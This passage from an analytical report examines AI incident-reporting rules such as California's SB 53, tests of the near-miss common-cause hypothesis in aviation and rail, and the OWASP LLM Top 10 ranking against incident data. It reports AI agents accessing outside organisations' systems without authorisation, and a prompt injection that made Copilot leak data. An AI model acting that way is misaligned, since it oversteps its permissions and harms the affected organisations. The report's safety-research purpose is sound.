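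Auditors could check whether a company had wrongly left events unreported, but only if they could choose what to examine. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier. The two groups also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

### Narrow triggers or near misses

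Narrow triggers have advantages. A company that can be fined for failing to report needs to know what the law requires, and "death or bodily injury" is much easier to apply than "reasonably foreseeable risk". A broad rule could also overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports, such as every blocked attempt by an agent to open a file. California's emergency services office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so incident reports are not its only source of information.

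But SB 53 is least clear in its most important category, the only one that covers events without harm. That category depends on an estimate of catastrophic risk, so it gives developers little legal certainty. The clear categories apply so rarely that they may produce no reports for years, and without reports an office can't tell whether every developer is complying or none is. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

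GovAI recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The latter matter because, as both OpenAI events show, a model can affect outsiders before its developer releases it. Near misses matter because they are more common than deadly incidents, and studying them is a faster and less harmful way to learn which safeguards fail.

Staff at the Finnish hospitals agreed well with a researcher about which reported medication errors were near misses, which suggests that near misses are not especially hard to recognise once someone has reported them. The Dutch reviewers of patient records found that deciding whether there is anything to report is harder. A rule for AI near misses would depend on that decision, which employees of the company concerned would make.

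Legal risk may also discourage candid reporting. Hoefer notes that a frank report on what failed and when engineers knew about it helps prevent the next incident, but would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. GovAI suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and openly. Such protection makes more sense for near misses than for injuries, because victims may need the same facts to get compensation.

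A single threshold probably cannot serve both purposes. Legislators could keep a narrow trigger for serious harm, with short deadlines and penalties, and add a second one for events without harm, with simpler reports and some protection for those who file them. The second trigger should depend on facts rather than estimates of risk, such as the chance of 50 deaths. It could be "an agent accessed or changed a system outside the company without authorisation", which would clearly include the Hugging Face breach and probably the wiki.

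Any such rule would still miss incidents at organisations that the law does not cover. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents, whose risks depend on their autonomy, tools and where people use them. Developers of openly available models also cannot observe most of what happens after people download the models. SB 53 encourages reports about smaller models but does not require them.

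The governor's office says that California designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. The law requires a yearly review, starting by January 2027, of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which all concern who has to report. But the review doesn't have to cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which determined the outcome in the Hugging Face case.

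### How much two events can prove

A single serious event that no rule requires a company to report proves there is a gap. The Hugging Face breach is such an event for California, and the wiki posts are for the EU code, if one thinks regulators should have heard about them. Neither event shows how large the gap is. California's coverage would be 98% if it had received 98 reports and missed only these two events, but zero if it had received no reports.

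The two events are also a poor sample. Both involved OpenAI, and both attracted attention partly because the rules did not cover them. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed cases in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those either. These cases make it less likely that the gap is limited to OpenAI, but they too are known only because someone chose to publish them or discovered them independently.

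California's first annual totals will show how many reports the state received. The number of events it should have heard about will still be missing, and company disclosures cannot supply it. An external auditor could estimate it by drawing a random sample from a developer's internal log of unexpected agent behaviour and applying each legal definition to every event in the sample. If two auditors did this separately, their results would also show whether people can apply the definitions consistently.

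## Whether incident categories predict later harm

People who classify incidents usually hope to prevent worse ones, so they want categories that predict harm. Predicting harm can mean several things. For example, an analyst may find rule violations more often in fatal accidents than in minor ones, but an airline with many reported violations this year will not necessarily have more crashes next year. Even if it does, a campaign against violations may not prevent any of those crashes.

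| Claim | What a fair test needs |
|---|---|
| Severity: a category is more common in serious accidents than in minor ones | Serious and minor accidents that investigators examined equally thoroughly, and coders who don't know how each one ended |
| Forecasting: counts of minor incidents anticipate serious ones | Counts from one period, harm from a later one, and a check that the categories do better than a simple total |
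| Prevention: acting on the categories reduces harm | A similar group where nobody acted, and a measure of harm that does not depend on the same reports |

### Severity in past accidents

Violations seem to be more common in severe accidents. Coders reviewed 14,436 American general aviation accidents from 1990 to 2000 in which the crew's actions played a part. They found violations in 30.5% of the fatal accidents but only about 9% of the others, while skill-based errors appeared in about 80% of both groups. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a similar pattern in a federal study of Alaskan accidents from 2004 to 2009. Among accidents with a violation, fatal ones outnumbered those with only serious injuries by seven to one. Among accidents with skill-based or decision errors, the numbers of fatal and serious-injury accidents were nearly equal.

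This makes sense because a pilot who botches a landing is usually close to the runway and moving slowly, while one who deliberately flies into cloud without the training for it may hit a mountain. But these figures cover only flights that ended in an accident. To know how dangerous it is to break a rule, someone would also have to count the flights on which pilots broke it and landed safely.

A study of only fatal accidents cannot test whether incident categories predict severity. Zohorsky (2020), in *Human Error in Commercial Fishing Vessel Accidents*, had four raters apply an adapted version of HFACS to fatal accidents on American fishing vessels. The most common factor was the physical environment, such as rough weather, which contributed to 20 of the 85 accidents analysed. Rough weather may be just as common in accidents that everyone survives, or on trips with no accident.

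Zohorsky tested instead whether the factors varied with the accident's location or the vessel's length, and found no significant association. This is only weak evidence that no association exists, because the raters' consensus produced just 108 factors, spread over 22 categories and six regions. The raters' average kappa was also only about 0.40, so coding mistakes could have hidden a real pattern. Zohorsky excluded 26 accidents with no survivors or witnesses because nobody could establish the cause. In 17 of these, the operator was alone on board, which may help explain the death.

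Even with minor accidents for comparison, the reasoning can be circular, because investigators and coders usually know how an accident ended. If someone died, they may look harder for a broken rule and judge the same decision more harshly, so the "violation" label can partly result from the accident's severity.

Serious accidents may have more recorded causes than near misses partly because they are investigated more thoroughly. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, found an average of 4.6 causes for each incident with a death or injury and 2.9 for each near miss. All the incidents with deaths or injuries had gone to formal inquiries with witnesses and technical experts, while a manager might investigate a near miss by interviewing the driver and writing a short report. Serious accidents may also have more causes to find, and Wright concluded that it was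 impossible to separate the two explanations.

Coders could reduce the circularity by working from narratives that stop just before the outcome. The narratives would still reflect the investigator's hindsight, because the investigator knew about the death when deciding what to look into. A similar problem affects MIT's classification of AI incidents, in which a language model assigns causes and rates severity from the same news reports. If one cause gets higher severity ratings, part of the reason may be how journalists write about deaths.

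Some researchers use "predict" differently, to mean inferring one code from others in the same accident. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2010) used 2,025 accidents to test whether problems at the higher levels of HFACS are associated with problems at the lower ones. Other codes explained about 37% of the variation in whether the crew had committed at least one unsafe act, but only 2% to 8% of the variation in each precondition, such as a pilot's mental state. In *Using Neural Networks to predict HFACS unsafe acts*, Harris and Li used a neural network to infer the unsafe acts in 523 military accidents from the preconditions, with about 74% accuracy.

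These associations could help an investigator decide what to look for next, but they cannot forecast accidents, because the data include only accidents. Such data can also mislead. In the ATSB's results, the odds that coders recorded an unsafe act by the crew were 78% lower when maintenance problems had contributed to the accident. If a faulty engine explains a crash, there is less need for a pilot's error to explain it, so the two causes look like alternatives even though bad maintenance does not make pilots more careful. The ATSB warns that accident data cannot establish causation, partly because investigators record a problem such as poor supervision only in the rare cases where it contributes to an accident.

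### Whether near misses and accidents share causes

The case for reporting AI near misses depends on the common-cause hypothesis, the idea that near misses and serious accidents have the same causes. H. W. Heinrich, who worked in the insurance industry, proposed it in 1931 with little supporting evidence. If the hypothesis is wrong, a company could study its near misses carefully and learn little about preventing deaths.

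Heinrich is better known for his ratio of 1 major injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Wright argues that both supporters and critics of the common-cause hypothesis have confused it with this ratio. A broken handrail could cause all of a factory's accidents, whatever the ratio of bruises to deaths, and that ratio could stay the same for years even if the bruises and deaths had no causes in common.

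Testing the hypothesis therefore requires data on causes. Wright used 240 incidents from one British railway company: 17 with a death or injury, 25 with only damage, and 198 near misses. They came from formal inquiries, from investigations of trains that had passed a signal at danger, and from drivers' confidential reports, which Wright followed up with interviews. Wright assigned 750 causes to them using a taxonomy with 21 codes in four groups, and compared each cause's share of the total instead of the number per incident, to allow for the deeper investigation of serious accidents. Wright's averages give these shares:

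| Group of causes | Death or injury | Damage only | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| Proximal, such as inattention or breaking a rule | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Intermediate, such as training or maintenance | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Distal, such as procedures or culture | 24% | 27% | 25% |

None of the four groups differed significantly between the levels of severity, but three of the 21 individual codes did: knowledge-based errors, training and procedures. All three made up a larger share of the causes in incidents with a death or injury than in near misses. Wright concluded that the results gave the hypothesis "qualified support".

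The support is weaker than three differences out of 21 suggests, because Wright used a strict significance threshold, which makes it easier to conclude that causes are similar. The threshold was 0.0125 for the four groups, to allow for the greater chance of a false alarm when running several tests. That precaution makes sense for claiming a difference, but Wright wanted to know whether the causes were similar. By the published chi-square values, the technical and intermediate groups have p-values of about 0.044 and 0.046, so both would have counted as different at the usual 0.05.

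There were also few serious incidents. Those with a death or injury had only 78 causes in total, so a code with a 5% share would appear about four times, and only a large difference would be detectable. Finding no difference in such a small sample doesn't show that none exists.

Comparing shares fully corrects for unequal investigation only if shallow investigations miss every kind of cause equally often. But Wright reports that investigations of signals passed at danger usually stopped at human or technical causes and often ignored the organisation. A formal inquiry would be more likely to find poor training or a bad procedure, which were two of the three codes that differed. The hypothesis could therefore be closer to the truth than the results suggest. A fairer test would compare the 17 formal inquiries into deaths and injuries with the 11 formal inquiries into near misses, although these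 samples are tiny.

The coding was not blind, because Wright, who had helped develop the taxonomy, both assigned the causes and sorted the incidents by severity. In a reliability trial on 14 incidents, two other coders agreed on 29 codes and disagreed on eight. This is reasonable agreement, but it does not show whether knowing the outcome influenced the coding.

Dutch data agree with the British data. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses involving signals passed at danger. The hypothesis is especially plausible for this kind of incident because the outcome depends so much on where it happens. A driver who misses a signal has a near miss if there is no conflicting traffic, but could kill people at a busy junction.

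The aviation evidence is less favourable. In 2006, David O'Hare compared accidents with incidents to see whether only luck separated them. According to *The development of the Schema-Action-World (SAW) taxonomy for understanding decision making*, he found that incidents were more often due to a failure to detect or diagnose a problem, while accidents were more often due to a poor choice of goal or strategy. The pilots in the two groups also differed in age, flying experience and previous involvement in hazardous events. *Cognitive failure analysis for aircraft accident investigation*, an earlier study of New Zealand aircraft by O'Hare, Wiggins and colleagues, reported that errors in selecting a goal were the most common cognitive errors in fatal accidents.

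Hindsight may explain some of this, since continuing towards an airport in bad weather looks like a poor choice of goal mainly when the aircraft crashes. But the railway results agree with O'Hare more than Wright's overall conclusion suggests. Wright's closest code to choosing the wrong goal is the knowledge-based error, which happens when people have to work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. These errors had the clearest link to accidents, being more common in incidents with deaths or injuries and in incidents with damage than in near misses. Lapses of attention were more common in near misses, but that difference was not significant.

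One possible reason is that some errors are easier to catch than others. If a pilot misreads an instrument, a colleague or an alarm may catch the mistake in seconds. A pilot with the wrong plan may keep following it and explain away the warnings. Near misses would then overrepresent the errors that safeguards can catch. The same could happen with AI agents. A company's log of blocked actions would contain many attempts to open forbidden files, but few harmful actions that looked like ordinary work.

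The researcher Andrew Hale proposed a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which only near misses that could have become serious share causes with serious accidents. This version is more plausible, but it requires someone to judge what could have happened. When Wright asked train drivers to make this judgment, they thought a third of the incidents they reported could have killed someone. A rating scale for the system's administrators was also unreliable.

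Comparing causes one at a time may also miss how they combine. Poor training and a confusing signal might each be common in near misses, but deadly mainly when they occur together. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) states the hypothesis in terms of networks of contributing factors, which can include such combinations. To test it, an analyst would need accident reports detailed enough to show how the factors were connected.

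### Forecasting harm from incident counts

A count of near misses can be a poor forecast of harm even when the two share causes, because people may not notice or report every near miss, and the near misses may differ in kind from the harm being forecast. At a Dutch chemical plant, Hale found that nearly all the injuries that kept people off work happened during activities such as walking around or using the stairs. A drop in these injuries would be weak evidence of a lower risk of explosion. Wright also describes a 1993 analysis by Tinline and a co-author that found little or no correlation between such injuries and chemical leaks, either within companies or between them. Wright rightly objects that the analysis does not disprove common causes, since it contains no data on causes, but it still suggests that the injury rate is a poor warning of leaks.

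Hospital reporting rates are even harder to interpret, because a high rate can be a good sign. Suppose one hospital has 1,000 incidents a year and its staff report 10% of them, while another has 500 and its staff report 60%. The second hospital has half as many incidents but three times as many reports. Its staff may report more because they expect managers to fix problems rather than punish whoever reports them, which is much of what people mean by a good safety culture. If the first hospital improved its culture, its reports would rise even if its patients became safer.

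Researchers can check a reporting rate against a measure that does not depend on the same staff's willingness to report, such as deaths or a review of patient records. Deaths are easy to count, but they depend heavily on how ill the patients were, and most have nothing to do with a reported incident. A hospital's reporting rate and its death rate could therefore be unrelated even if staff reported every incident. Record reviews are closer to what a reporting system is meant to measure. At the Dutch hospital that de Feijter and colleagues studied, death reviews showed that a low count of diagnostic errors in staff reports did not mean that few had occurred.

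Fear of punishment can affect what people report as well as how often. On most of the British network that Wright studied, equipment automatically detected trains that passed a signal at danger, so drivers could not hide the event. But they would be taken off driving duties after three such incidents, and they often told investigators as little as possible. Wright discarded 26 of the 116 investigations (22%) because they had too little information to code, compared with seven of the 194 incidents (4%) that drivers had reported confidentially. Wright's follow-up interviews probably account for part of the difference. Still, an organisation that punishes people for incidents may count events accurately but their causes very poorly.

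The best evidence that categories can predict anything comes from audits, in which inspectors look for problems instead of waiting for reports. *Predictive models of safety based on audit findings* (Hsiao, Drury and colleagues, 2013) used audit records and monthly incident reports from two airlines over more than six and a half years. Two people classified the human errors in the audit findings with a version of HFACS for aircraft maintenance, and a neural network used the categories to predict later incident rates. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual rates. Predictions from the number of audit findings, or from earlier incident rates, did much worse.

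This is the right comparison to make because it shows what the categories add to a simple count. A correlation of 0.6 means that the predictions account for about 36% of the variation in incident rates, which would be useful to a safety manager. But only the neural network, not a simpler statistical model, predicted well at both airlines. Neural networks can fit accidental patterns in a short series, and six and a half years is only about 80 months, so the method needs testing at other airlines. The models also predicted the rate of reported incidents, not accidents, so a change in reporting could look like a change in safety.

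Hsiao and colleagues overstate the result when they say it proved a causal link between human error and flight safety. A busy season could increase both maintenance errors and incidents without either causing the other. In that case, the categories could still be useful for forecasting, but correcting the errors might not reduce the incidents.

Compared with the categories, recent incidents may predict later harm better than the two-airline study suggests. Wang's study of Taiwanese airlines, *Using the Counterpropagation Fuzzy Neural Network to Predict the Flight Safety Performance*, found that the incident rates of the current and previous month were vital predictors of safety performance, which Wang also measured by incident rates. Supervision and preconditions mattered more than the unsafe acts themselves. Since incident rates often change slowly, anyone who claims that a taxonomy forecasts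 harm should first show that its forecasts are more accurate than assuming next month will be like this one.

Reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID) depend on press attention, so a model could forecast next month's count by predicting what journalists will write about, without predicting harm. A useful test would need an outcome from another source, such as insurance claims or injuries recorded by hospitals.

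### Acting on the categories

None of the studies so far tests whether acting on the categories prevents harm. Such a test requires an intervention, and it is often unclear which one would address a given category. As part of a NASA safety programme, Wiegmann and Rantanen (2002), in *Defining the Relationship Between Human Error Classes and Technology Intervention Strategies*, tried to match HFACS's types of error with technologies that might reduce them. They collected 100 aviation technologies and developed prototype tables of errors against technologies, but left a detailed review of the evidence and tests on real cases to later phases. They warned that a new technology can cause new kinds of error.

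The before-and-after comparison planned for American pilots' reports has a serious weakness. An airline will tend to act on a category with an unusually high count, which is partly due to chance. Suppose there are 20 categories, each averaging 10 reports a year, with random variation. In a typical year, the highest count will be about 16. The next year, that category will fall back to about 10 on average, a drop of nearly 40%, even if the airline does nothing.

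A comparison group allows for this if the airline chooses it in the same way as the group it trains. For example, the airline could find several aircraft fleets with unusually many unstable approaches, pick half of them at random for new training, and train the rest a year later. If unstable approaches fell from 40 to 24 in the trained fleets and from 40 to 32 in the others, about half of the trained fleets' improvement would probably have happened anyway.

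The airline should count the unstable approaches from flight recorders, not from pilots' reports. Training draws attention to a problem, so pilots may report it more often even as it becomes rarer. An analyst who relied on the reports could conclude that successful training had made the problem worse.

Each category's share of accidents is also a poor measure of whether safety programmes work. Between 1990 and 2000, the proportions of American general aviation accidents involving skill-based errors, decision errors and violations stayed roughly level. The proportions would also have stayed level if safety programmes had halved every type of accident, so we can't conclude from them that a decade of programmes achieved nothing.

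Even a successful intervention would not prove that the taxonomy was necessary, because the airline's safety staff might have chosen the same training after reading a few dozen reports. Researchers could test what classification adds by giving some hospitals or airlines the classified counts along with the original reports, giving others only the reports, and comparing how much harm occurs after each organisation has chosen its own measures. Serious harm is rare, so many organisations would have to take part, which would make the study expensive.

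AI developers can run part of this experiment much more easily than airlines, which can't repeat a flight under the same conditions. Developers can give one team an agent's classified failures and another team only the raw logs, ask each to propose a fix, and run both versions of the agent on the same new tasks. The result would apply only to failures that occur in tests. After releasing a system, developers would still have to measure harm that depends on how people use it.

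## Expert lists of AI threats compared with incident counts

When there are too few incidents to count, people often rank threats by asking experts. The best-known example in AI is OWASP's top ten security risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs). In 2026, two of the list's leaders compared the experts' ranking with thousands of public records for the first time and found only weak agreement.

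### How experts made the list

The list began with research papers rather than incidents. In the spring of 2023, the software executive Steve Wilson collected papers on the security of language models and summarised them with ChatGPT. According to O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, he then asked ChatGPT to draft a top ten in the style of OWASP's list for web applications. OWASP reports that nearly 500 experts later joined the project and more than 125 of them contributed actively. They wrote up 43 threats and voted in several rounds to cut them to ten. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time.

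About 29 people scored 20 candidate risks by importance for the 2026 edition of the OWASP list. Ten candidates came from the previous list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that OWASP merged into existing entries. Hundreds of experts may have contributed to the whole document, as OWASP (2026) says, but only those 29 or so scored the risks.

OWASP relies far more on data for its web list. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) draws eight of its ten categories from tests of more than 2.8 million applications and two from a survey of practitioners. The tests measure the share of applications with each weakness, which averaged 3.73% for broken access control. Nobody has comparable figures for language model applications. Public databases list some of the failures, but not how many applications people tested or used.

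### From 7,714 records to a ranking

Wilson and Kyriakos Lambros describe the comparison in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Wilson founded and leads the project behind the list and Lambros co-leads it, so they were checking their own work. To their credit, they published an unflattering result along with most of the data and the code. The analysis had five steps:

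1. They collected 7,714 records from three databases of software vulnerabilities and the AIAAIC Repository, and obtained usable labels for 6,639.
2. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each assigned every record to one of the 20 risks or marked it "out of scope".
3. One of the authors classified 1,200 records to create reference labels, first from the text alone and then again after seeing the models' votes.
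4. They used these labels and 323 other hand checks to estimate precision and recall for each category.
5. A statistical model corrected the counts for misclassification and produced a range of plausible ranks for each risk.

The "incident" ranking is mostly a ranking of published flaws rather than incidents in the usual sense. About 95% of the records (6,297) come from the vulnerability databases, where a record describes a flaw in a product whether or not anyone has exploited it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records about AI agents and found a large difference between disclosed flaws and real events. Only five of the 285 records from research demonstrations and responsible disclosures involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the 202 from real attacks and accidents.

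Many records also had little to do with language models, and the three models classified 2,394 as out of scope. Lambros and Wilson give examples such as biased hiring tools and faulty facial recognition, but only 342 records came from the AIAAIC, so at least 2,052 of the out-of-scope records must have come from the vulnerability databases. Most were probably ordinary software flaws that happened to match a search term such as "AI".

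The reference labels are a weak point too. Before seeing the models' votes, the reviewer disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time. The final labels differ from the consensus in only 553 of the 1,200 cases (46%). If the 75% applies to all 1,200, the reviewer switched to the models' answer in about 350 cases after seeing it. The votes may have revealed real mistakes, but the reviewer may also have deferred to them. Other researchers can recalculate the error rates from the reviewer's original labels, which are public, or have a second person label the same records.

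The paper also does not make clear which classifier produced the counts. It describes the three-model vote, with its out-of-scope option, but later says the base classifier never used that option. That classifier therefore put every record into some category, although about 38% of the reference cases belonged in none.

### Correcting the counts

The classifier's precision varied enormously between categories:

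| Category | Precision | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 93% | |
| Supply chain | 93% | |
| Cross-modal safety bypass | 44% | A deepfake could also be misinformation |
| Fine-tuning that subverts alignment | 33% | Based on a single check |
| Hidden context exposure | 31% | Attackers often expose hidden instructions to prepare a prompt injection |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 13% | Easily confused with data poisoning |

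The 33% figure means very little because it rests on one check, which found a wrong label. The calculation starts with every precision from 0% to 100% equally likely, which makes the estimate (correct labels + 1) / (checks + 2). With no correct labels in one check, the estimate is 1/3, with a 90% interval from 3% to 78%.

A simple version of the correction for misclassification is:

estimated true cases = cases filed × precision / recall

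Suppose the classifier files 100 records under vector and embedding weaknesses, which are flaws in how an application stores and looks up information for a model. At 13% precision, about 13 of the 100 belong there. But the classifier may also have filed other true cases elsewhere, so the estimate depends heavily on recall:

| Recall | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13 |
| 50% | 26 |
| 10% | 130 |
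| 1% | 1,300 |

Correcting for low precision lowers the estimate, and correcting for low recall raises it. The paper confuses the two when it says that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections".

The correction depends on error rates, and some of these are guesses. For the AIAAIC's news-based records, the paper had no direct measure of recall in 16 of the 20 categories, so it assumes a recall of about 1%, with a 90% range of roughly 0.05% to 2.9%. By the simple formula, one true case could stand for anything from 34 to nearly 2,000. Precision for these records wasn't measured either, and the paper assumes an average of 50%. The misinformation count depends heavily on these records, so misinformation's position in the incident ranking is much less certain than a corrected count might suggest.

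The formula is also no help when a record fits several categories equally well. A deepfake video made to influence an election could count as misinformation, "weaponized LLM abuse" or cross-modal safety bypass. Moving such records from one category to another changes the ranking even though the incidents are the same.

### How far the rankings agree

Lambros and Wilson measured agreement between the two rankings with weighted kappa, treating the experts and the incident data as two coders who had ranked the same risks. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the result is compatible with both no agreement beyond chance and moderate agreement. The interval is wide partly because the comparison covers only 17 risks. They excluded the other three because nearly all the records for those risks came from one type of source.

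The five largest disagreements were:

| Risk | Expert rank (90% range) | Incident rank (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploitation of MCP tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponized LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

The ranges overlap for three of these risks, so the two rankings differ most clearly on prompt injection and misinformation. Sensitive information disclosure was near the top of both.

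The paper nevertheless calls the expert ranking "robust", partly because it did not change when four "frontier" models reclassified the records. But reclassifying records cannot change the result of a survey, so this tested only whether the incident ranking depended on the choice of classifier. Three of the four models had already voted on the records, and all four dated from 2024 or 2025, well behind the best models available in August 2026.

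A more useful check compared the base classifier's ranking with the ranking from the reference labels. The correlation was 0.918, so classification errors probably did not change the order much, assuming the one reviewer was usually right.

The classifier reproduced only 26% of the labels on a separate set of 46 incidents involving AI agents, which another OWASP group had selected and labelled. This suggests that the labels do not transfer well, although Lambros and Wilson call it corroboration. The classifier may have misunderstood the incidents, or the two groups may have applied the categories differently. Both explanations matter for the new agent risks, because a risk can look rare if the classifier seldom recognises it.

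### Foresight or familiarity

The weak agreement may mean that experts know about dangers missing from the databases. This is plausible for persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information or instructions in what an agent remembers between sessions, and for attacks through MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. Both risks are new, and a list meant to warn people should include such risks before there are hundreds of victims.

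The databases are also badly suited to recording prompt injection. Lambros explains in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) that a vulnerability record usually describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. With prompt injection, the model follows untrusted text, so there may be no faulty version to name and no patch to release.

According to the official list, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, another reason for the low count is that security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks become public. This may be true, but researchers can't infer it from a low count alone, because the count would also be low if the risk were simply rare. They would need to know how many attacks people attempted and how many the defences stopped.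 The explanation is less convincing because Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them.

The other interpretation is that experts rank risks by how much people talk about them. The first draft came from research papers, and prompt injection has been first in all three editions. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that recent reading and the previous year's list may influence voters. The voters' narrow range for prompt injection (first or second) shows that they agree, but people who read the same papers and attend the same conferences could easily make the same mistake.

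Voters put misinformation near the bottom, even though it was second in the incident ranking. The gap seems to support this interpretation, but voters may not regard misinformation as a security problem. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice can do serious harm without anyone attacking it, and a security specialist could reasonably leave that risk to someone else.

Experts can also cast the same vote because a threat is familiar or because they foresee harm from it. For example, they may talk about prompt injection constantly because it is dangerous, and then rank it first because they have heard so much about it.

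### Why the counts cannot settle it

The experts scored importance, which presumably includes how bad an attack could be, whereas the incident ranking counts records and ignores severity. If one kind of attack causes 100 minor leaks and another causes two disasters, a good expert could rank the second kind first. Even experts with perfect foresight might therefore have a low kappa against a ranking by frequency.

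Allowing only one category per record makes the comparison harder still. Kumar and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Prompt injection was the method and disclosure was the result, so a classifier limited to one category would leave out the other. ACCERS, the taxonomy for pilots' reports, had the same problem with "human error" and "human factors". Lambros and Wilson's base classifier assigned too many records to sensitive information disclosure. Some of these may have been prompt injections, which would make disclosure look more common than it is and prompt injection rarer. Allowing both a cause and a consequence for each record would show how often this happens.

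The two rankings are not fully independent either. Researchers look for the flaws their field considers important and publish what they find. In Kumar's main sample of 336 records, 75 came from a single security research site. If its owner became interested in a different kind of attack, the counts could change considerably even if attackers did nothing new. Agreement between experts and databases is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because both may reflect what security researchers are interested in.

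Later records could provide a somewhat better test. If the voters foresaw the danger from memory poisoning, harmful cases should become more common over the next few years. But listing a threat prominently also encourages people to look for it, so actual harm should be counted separately from flaws that researchers have demonstrated.

### The 75/25 blend

OWASP combined the two rankings by weighting the vote at 75% and the incident data at 25%. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgment. That caution is understandable because the incident ranks are so uncertain, but the data don't show that 75% is the right weight.

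The choice makes a big difference when the rankings conflict. Applying the weights directly to the ranks gives prompt injection an average of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, where lower means more important. The same calculation for other weights gives:

| Weight on the vote | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.75 | 10.25 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 25% | 9.25 | 4.75 |

Misinformation ranks above prompt injection once the vote's weight falls below about 45%. OWASP blends scores rather than ranks, so its threshold would differ, but the order would still depend on the chosen weight.

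If the vote and the counts were independent estimates of the same quantity, the more accurate one should get more weight. Lambros and Wilson estimated the errors in the counts, but nobody has measured how accurate the vote is. If the vote measures importance while the counts measure frequency, their average is hard to interpret.

The incident data did not directly affect three of the ten published positions. Recall could not be estimated for data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, or vector and embedding weaknesses, so the vote alone determined their ranks. Unbounded consumption, in which an attacker or a runaway process uses up computing resources, rose from tenth to sixth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to a broader definition that now emphasises cost.

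The published order is also more precise than the analysis supports. Lambros and Wilson could not separate the last four risks (misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling), but the official list still ranks them seventh to tenth. A one-place difference among them is not a good reason for a company to change its budget.

Blending the two rankings is still a reasonable way to produce a single list, and it is better than ignoring the incident data. But readers would learn more from seeing them side by side, with their ranges and a note on which entries rely on the vote alone. They could then investigate disagreements such as the one over misinformation, which its combined rank of seventh mostly hides. The web list reserves two places for the survey, which keeps its sources more separate and lets voters add a neglected risk without reordering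 everything else.

### Checks of other threat taxonomies

Researchers have mainly checked whether MITRE ATLAS leaves out any attacks, because it does not rank them by importance. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) compiled 93 threats in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems*, with 26 from ATLAS's own incidents, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They found several that ATLAS did not cover, including leaks of data that models had memorised and ways to copy commercial language models through their public interfaces.

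Some of these gaps may be deliberate. ATLAS relies on documented attacks rather than possible future ones, as the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) points out, so it may leave out some threats described in research papers. The AI Incident Database is also an imperfect test, because *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) found that its reports do not clearly identify the attackers' techniques or the models they targeted.

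All 451 relevant records in Kumar's registry are assigned to at least one category in OWASP's separate top ten for AI agents. This may overstate how well the list covers incidents, because automatic rules alone assigned the categories for 175 of the records, and the average record has more than two categories. A second person reviewed the records after seeing the existing labels, so independent agreement was not measured. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against using the counts to rank risks.

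Studying a few attacks closely can reveal gaps in a framework without any ranking or counting. *Closing the Chain* (2025) compared security frameworks with three major attacks on the software supply chain (SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils). When the researchers found a defensive measure missing from one framework, two of them checked that it was also missing from the ten frameworks it draws on. When asked, the framework's authors agreed with the gaps and planned to fill them in a future version. Even one well-documented attack is enough to show that a list is incomplete, though three are too few to show which measures matter most.

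## What can be tested when incidents are few

Showing that a taxonomy works takes more cases than finding a gap in it, and most samples of AI incidents are small. MIT's reliability pilot used 10 incidents, and GMF's first batch had 41. Such samples can still support some conclusions if the people who publish them also work out how uncertain those conclusions are.

### What 10 or 30 incidents can show

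If two coders agree on 7 of 10 incidents, their raw agreement is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93%. They might agree on only a third of all incidents, or on nearly all of them. Adding incidents narrows the interval slowly:

| Incidents on which coders agree | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 21 of 30 | 51% to 85% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 79% |

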